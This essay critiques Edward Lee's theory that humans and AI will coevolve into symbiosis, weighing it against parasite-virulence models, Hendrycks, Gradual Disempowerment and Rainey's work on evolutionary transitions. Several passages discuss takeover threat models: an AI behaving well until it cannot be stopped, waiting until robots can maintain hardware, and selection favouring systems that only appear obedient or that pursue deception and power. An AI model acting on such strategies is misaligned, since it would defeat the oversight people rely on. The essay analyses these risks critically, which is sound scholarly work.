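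Lee's main evidence is the failure of privacy laws, which he says have produced little except small print and annoying pop-ups. He blames the assumption that changing what companies do is enough. But a consent pop-up mostly leaves companies free to collect data, as long as they tell users and let them choose. Lee himself says that people give up their privacy even when told explicitly that companies will abuse their information. This counts against his proposal to educate the public, which would have to work much better than the pop-ups do. A law that prohibited some kinds of data collection might do better than either pop-ups or education.

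He also says that outlawing specific technologies "will not be effective". But some bans have worked. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Those chemicals came from a limited number of factories, whereas anyone can copy a program. So Lee's doubt is reasonable for software that is already public, but less convincing for training a new frontier model, which takes large data centers full of specialized chips.

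Lee's support for open-source AI follows from his view of control. In Lee and Steffen's 2023 interview, he said that keeping the mechanisms hidden is "probably a fool's errand" and that openness allows good uses that no company would find profitable, though he accepted that it also allows bad ones. He also said that any powerful technology requires "societal control and regulation", and that nobody yet knows how to regulate AI.

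These positions are hard to combine. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so an open release gives up one of the better opportunities for a nudge. Lee can answer that secrecy would eventually fail. That may be true, but even a delay could be useful if people spent it preparing.

### Users and companies

Lee's account seems to shift blame from companies to their customers. He writes that Facebook users share the blame with Mark Zuckerberg for distorted elections, and even for the design of the software that made the distortion possible. He says the company might have built something entirely different if users had been happy to pay for social networking.

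But users had little chance to show what they would pay for. Facebook didn't offer a paid version without advertising until 2023, when it introduced one in Europe. Users also have less power than companies. One user leaving has little effect, while a company can test many versions of a page and keep whichever holds people's attention longest.

Lee says that the people who create a technology "certainly play a role", but that blaming them alone leads to ineffective regulation. On the podcast he argued that nobody needed to decide to make Facebook addictive, because addictive programs spread. A law aimed at that supposed decision would therefore be ineffective.

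Tobacco suggests that he is partly right. Smokers' habits helped to select addictive cigarettes, and governments reduced smoking partly through measures aimed at smokers, such as taxes, indoor bans and health education. But governments can act on users without excusing companies. They also restricted tobacco advertising, and American courts held tobacco companies liable for deceiving the public.

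Werthner and Hagedorn emphasize responsibility more in their foreword to Lee's German edition. They write that neither technology nor economics determines technological progress, and that people are responsible for what they do. Lee isn't a determinist either, since he thinks evolution is unpredictable and that people can nudge it. But he said on the podcast that autonomous machines will soon cause harm for which nobody can find a responsible human. Holding the machine responsible would make sense only if it could reason about causes, which Lee thinks requires a first-person self. He also thinks nobody could ever be sure a machine had one.

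### Reviews of *The Coevolution*

The book's academic reviewers liked it, on the whole. Ellen Ahlness of the University of Washington, writing in *Philosophy in Review*, praised its careful definitions and found it even more accessible than *Plato and the Nerd*. Ahlness mostly summarizes the chapters and doesn't test the evolutionary argument, but expects skeptical readers to accuse Lee of anthropomorphizing machines. Ahlness reports his reply that whether machines are really alive matters less than whether the metaphor helps people understand them.

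That reply doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a useful metaphor can still mislead in places. When Lee attributes bad outcomes to a technology's "procreative prowess", for example, readers can easily forget that a company chose to show people more of whatever kept them online.

Two reviews of the German edition followed in 2024. *Edward Ashford Lee* (Sanders, 2024) ran to two pages in the journal *Widerspruch*. The sociologist Tanja Kubes wrote a longer review, *Homo ex machina* (Kubes, 2024), for the website Soziopolis. She considers Lee's small book an important aid in facing a real challenge, a change in what it means to be human.

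Kubes explains that Lee builds on three stages of human evolution described by the biologist Kevin Laland. At first, genes adapted to the environment. Then genes and culture changed together, as when dairy farming favored adults who could digest milk. Later, people responded to the problems their culture created mainly through further cultural change. Lee adds a fourth stage, in which human intelligence develops through interaction with machines whose workings people understand less and less.

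Her first objection is that Lee rejects digital creationism but does not say how to steer toward a good outcome in practice. Ahlness, by contrast, describes chapter 13, which the German edition includes, as practical recommendations. Lee does list measures in *Are We Losing Control?*, but they are too broad to give a legislator much to put into a bill.

Kubes also objects that Lee ignores the scholars who have long written about how people and things shape one another, among them Donna Haraway, Bruno Latour and Karen Barad. She says the full English book ignores them too. She has a stake in the matter, having proposed a related theory with Thomas Reinhardt, and she is half sorry about the omission and half pleased that an engineer reached a similar position independently. Latour's critics had long complained that treating people and things alike makes it harder to hold anyone responsible,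 and Lee's writing about Facebook could have benefited from that debate.

Kubes seems to contradict Lee when she writes that he doesn't mean his biological language metaphorically at all, since he told the podcast that living digital beings are a metaphor. In his September 2017 essay for Plato and the Nerd, Lee called the Darwinian evolution of memes "more of an analogy", and said that running programs resemble living things more closely than memes do. Kubes and Lee both have a case, because he seems to mean "living" as a metaphor and "evolving" more or less literally.

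## Why Lee expects symbiosis instead of takeover, and the objections

Lee's forecast relies on the part of his biology that he means literally. If people and machines really are evolving together, then what biologists know about partnerships between species should give some idea of where the process will lead. Lee made the argument most fully on the FUTURES Podcast, and it goes roughly like this:

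1. Machines depend on people in order to improve and spread. If people stopped working on them, they wouldn't progress very rapidly.
2. When one living thing depends on another and badly harms it, one or both of them will probably die out.
3. People also fight back. When a harmful program appears, they find ways to suppress it.
4. So harmful changes in technology should tend to disappear, while changes that suit both sides should last.
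5. People already depend heavily on machines too. So the partnership will probably become closer, and may be nearing obligate symbiosis.

Lee said that machines were very dependent on people "right now", so step 1 describes 2020 and may not hold in the future. Step 5 is consistent with humanity surviving without computers. Lee expects mass starvation if someone turned them all off, but Kubes reads him as accepting that the species could still survive, though most people would not.

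### Illness and invasion

Lee compares machines to the bacteria in the human gut partly because both relationships are so unequal. On the podcast, he said that a single human being is far more complex than all the computers on the planet combined. People still need the bacteria, and someone who takes too many antibiotics can become extremely sick or even die. In his 2017 essay for Plato and the Nerd, he wrote that the bacteria help people digest food and technology helps them think.

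The comparison allows for a lot of harm. Many people carry the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile* without noticing, but it can kill them if antibiotics wipe out its competitors. Lee expects things to go wrong between people and machines too, and told Rorotoko readers to treat bad outcomes as "illnesses, not invasions". He called this view "no less scary" than a war with machines, because the people also change. Someone fighting an invasion tries to defeat the enemy, whereas a doctor tries to prevent an illness or treat it without killing the patient. The doctor's approach seems better for social media, since most users want to keep it.

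But calling something an illness doesn't show that it will be mild or stay under control. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey gives the example of a few cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that can spread from one animal to another (Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*). Each began as an animal's own cells, escaped the body's controls, and now evolves as a separate, parasitic population, which makes the illness quite like an invasion.

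Lee cites WannaCry as an example of people suppressing an illness. In May 2017, this program locked the files on more than 200,000 computers and demanded ransom. Lee compares the response to inoculating the machines with antibodies. People did stop WannaCry quickly. Microsoft had already released a fix for the flaw it used, and a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, accidentally activated an off switch in the program. But in June another program, NotPetya, used the same flaw and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate.

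WannaCry also couldn't detect people's efforts to stop it and adapt. Bostrom's argument is about a system that could, and would have reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. Success against ordinary malware is only weak evidence that people could control such a system.

WannaCry better supports another of Lee's points, that people are the more dangerous partner. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for it, and its makers used an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and failed to keep secret. Lee told Steffen that humans have "a rather grim track record" of using technology against one another (Lee and Steffen), and he doubted that any measures could guarantee ethical use of AI. But this isn't a reason to worry less about machines, because one dangerous thing people can do is build machines that no longer depend on people.

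### Why parasites don't always become mild

Step 2 resembles an old belief in biology that parasites evolve to be harmless because a parasite that kills its host loses its home. In 2020, Lee applied this idea to the coronavirus, saying it had spread better than some deadlier viruses because it killed fewer of the people it infected.

Roy Anderson and Robert May explained in *Coevolution of Hosts and Parasites* (1982) why parasites need not become mild. The standard formula for how well an infection spreads is

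R0 = βN/(μ + γ + α)

R0 is the average number of new infections that one infected host causes when every other host is susceptible. β is the rate of transmission, and N is the number of hosts available to infect. The denominator adds the rates at which infections end: μ is the rate at which hosts die of other causes, γ is the rate at which they recover, and α is the extra death rate the parasite causes. When strains compete for the same hosts, the one with the highest R0 usually displaces the others.

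If a parasite could reduce α without changing anything else, R0 would rise and selection would favor harmlessness, as Lee expects. But harm and spread often go together, because a virus that makes more copies of itself tends to make its host both sicker and more infectious. Suppose that μ + γ = 1 and that transmission rises with harm, so that βN = 4√α:

| Harm (α) | Spread (βN) | Rate at which infections end (μ + γ + α) | R0 |
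|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |

In this example, selection favors α = 1, well above zero. A very mild strain, with α below about 0.07, would die out because each infection would cause less than one new infection.

Something like this happened in Australia after scientists released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits. At first the virus killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Milder strains became dominant within a few years, but the most common ones still killed most infected rabbits.

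Lee himself says that addictive programs spread best, which links harm to spread in software. The formula also counts only harm that ends the infection. If an app makes people unhappy without driving them away, their unhappiness doesn't limit its spread, so α would be close to zero however miserable they were.

Step 3 supports Lee's argument here. People usually fight the worst harms hardest, so γ rises with α. If μ + γ in the example were 1 + α instead of 1, the most successful level of harm would fall from 1 to 0.5, which is a real improvement but still not zero. People also can only fight harm they notice.

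A bigger problem is that there is only one humanity. Myxoma strains competed across millions of rabbits, so a strain that killed too fast could lose to a milder one. A machine takeover might happen only once and affect everyone. Step 2 would still be true, but would help nobody, if a machine destroyed humanity and then broke down because no one was left to repair it.

### How much machines still need people

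In slides for a September 2022 summer school in Vienna, Lee said that computers and software depend on people, as their breeders and midwives, to procreate, and that people depend on computers and software to run finance, commerce and transportation.

People now do much less of the midwifery for software that Lee had in mind, which was recombining and changing code. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of the research behind the next models. People still chose the goals, paid for the training and decided what to release.

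But machines still depend on people for their hardware. The most advanced chips come from a few plants, mostly in Taiwan. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts. People also build and repair power lines and data centers. Mumford wrote in May 2026 that even a toddler in a crowded room can do things with objects that remain extremely difficult for robots. If everyone stopped work tomorrow, the data centers would soon lose power, so step 1 is still true.

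It is less clear how much this dependence protects people. An AI system that wanted control and could plan ahead would have a reason to wait until robots could do the repairs, but not to give up on control. The dependence also mainly protects the people whose work the machines need, such as those who run chip plants and power stations, and they are a small part of humanity.

Needing someone also doesn't mean treating them well. Mumford illustrates symbiosis with cows, which give people milk in return for shelter and opportunities to breed. There are more than a billion cattle, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627, so cattle have done very well in evolutionary terms. But people decide where cattle live, when they breed and when they die.

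Lee has noticed that step 1 might not last. In his 2022 slides, he asks whether machines that increasingly design and maintain themselves are developing autopoiesis, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used for a process that sustains and reproduces itself. He concludes on the last slide that they are developing a form of it. If that continues, the partnership will need a basis other than the machines' needs. In 2017, Lee advised nurturing the codependence, which would presumably mean keeping some human work necessary on purpose. Companies have a strong incentive to do the opposite, because they save money whenever a machine can do without a paid person.

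### Competition without symbiosis

Other writers agree with Lee that competition shapes AI more than any designer's plan does, but they expect a worse outcome. Their arguments bear directly on his, though they were not written to answer him.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution will work against people. He expects that companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI, with less supervision, will tend to beat their rivals, who will then have to do the same. The AI systems best at getting people to keep and copy them will spread. Hendrycks thinks this will favor selfish behavior, including deception and the pursuit of power, even if nobody wants it.

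Hendrycks and Lee agree that natural selection can happen outside biology and that bad outcomes can occur without bad people, but they disagree about the direction of selection. Hendrycks considers whether cooperation might evolve between people and AI as it has between animals that exchange favors, but doubts that it would last once people had little to offer. So the disagreement depends largely on step 1.

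Lee could reply that customers do much of the selecting and mostly want AI that does what they ask, just as breeders wanted dogs that didn't bite. That demand probably explains why companies work hard to make their models obedient. But customers can select only for what they can see. If a system that merely seems obedient is cheaper or more capable than one that really is, they may well choose it.

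Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues describe a slower loss of control in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to work, buy, vote, fight and pay taxes. If AI can do more of this, these institutions will have less need to keep people satisfied. A government that gets most of its money from AI companies instead of from taxing workers, and uses machines as police, could ignore its people more easily, as some oil-rich governments do now. People might lose nearly all their influence, perhaps permanently, without any AI system revolting.

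This objection is difficult for Lee because it accepts much of his account, including that the change is gradual, that nobody is in charge of it, and that no alien species invades. He sees parts of the problem himself. In his 2022 slides, he says that machines make people more predictable in order to predict them better, and that human decisions are no longer independent of machines. In the interview with Steffen, he worried about AI systems learning from fake scientific papers that other AI systems had written. If society gave machines more trust and responsibility while this was happening, he said, "we could end up in a very bad place".

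But Lee expects people and machines to depend more on each other. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to depend more on machines while institutions depend less on people. Their argument requires AI to replace most human work, which it hadn't done by late 2026. Most people could lose their influence while a minority still kept the machines running, so the argument doesn't require machines to run their own chip plants.

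### People as mitochondria

Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg took the idea of symbiosis further than Lee in a 2025 article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They asked whether people and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes did when they merged to form the first complex cell. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes one possible division of labor, in which people provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information. In the same piece, Hochberg says such a change wouldn't be "necessarily threatening", since many of life's great transitions involved some loss of autonomy and led to more stable forms of organization. But he and Rainey also warn that AI evolving by Darwinian rules could become uncontrollable.

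Rainey's earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), suggests a simple way selection could act on people and AI together. In its example, society requires everyone to carry an AI device, and each child gets one with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. The pairs of person and device would then vary, and children's pairs would resemble their parents'. If some pairs left more offspring than others, selection would act on the pair and make the person and the device more dependent on each other.

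An experiment in the same paper shows why selecting for partnerships matters. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell put equal numbers of red and green bacteria in 60 small wells. The two kinds differed only in their fluorescent color and growth rate, with green growing slightly faster. Every 48 hours the experimenters discarded the communities in half of the wells and used each remaining community to start two new ones. Green had taken over everywhere after 35 rounds when they chose which communities to keep at random, but both colors survived when they kept the ones closest to an even mix.

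Lee's forecast resembles the second version, in which selection preserves the partnership. But that version applies to people and machines only if many separate partnerships compete and the balanced ones do best. Otherwise the partner that grows faster may replace the other.

Companies might be the most realistic example of competing partnerships. Lee says in his slides that a company and its software each survive and evolve only if the other does. In a 2026 paper, Rainey suggests that a business could put its routines and knowledge into an AI system, copy the system to a new place and recruit people there to work with it. Competition would then favor the combinations of people and AI that copied themselves most reliably, and the people who kept their jobs would probably be those who complied with the AI.

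Lee likes the merger of the two microbes because it ended in cooperation, but the partners didn't end up equal. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondria and lost most of its genes. Rainey's argument differs most from Lee's over this inequality. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey warns that people could end up like the mitochondria, in "an essential but subordinate role", and that having created AI would not protect them. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports the same possibility from the joint article, along with the hope that studying past transitions will help people keep their agency.

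So even if Lee is right that people and machines will become inseparable, people could still lose control. (They might not gain a shared mind in exchange. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what more a combination of people and AI would need, beyond evolving as one individual, before it could also think as one.)

### When programs improve themselves

Unlike these writers, Mumford responds to Lee by name. He discusses OpenClaw, an assistant app that needs unlimited access to its user's devices. He calls it a mutation that "will likely go extinct" because it sometimes deleted important files and answered emails in the wrong tone. This is a small-scale example of step 3 in Lee's argument.

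But the self-written updates that worry Mumford would, in his view, make AI's evolution Lamarckian. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck argued in the early 1800s that living things pass on changes they acquire during their lives. In the usual example, a giraffe stretches its neck to reach high leaves and has calves with longer necks. Genes mostly don't work like this, but an AI system that improved itself could pass the improvement directly to its successors.

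Software was already partly Lamarckian, since programmers repair a program in use and put the repair in the next version. Rainey's 2026 paper makes a similar comparison with the retraining of AI models. Having the machine make the repair would be new. People could still reject it, but they would have less time to notice a harmful change before more changes followed, and step 3 depends on their noticing.

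Mumford also worries about motives. He thinks that all natural life has a drive for power over its surroundings and a drive to protect and nurture its offspring, and that AI systems able to act in the world have only the drive for power. "All natural life" is too broad, because most fish abandon their eggs, but his worry doesn't depend on that claim. The gut bacteria in Lee's comparison don't care about people either, and Lee relies on mutual dependence to keep both partners safe. If machines become less dependent on people, people will have more reason to ask whether the machines care about them.

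Lee argued that machines teach people to program, partly to answer the fear that machines would learn to program themselves. That answer is weaker now that AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it.
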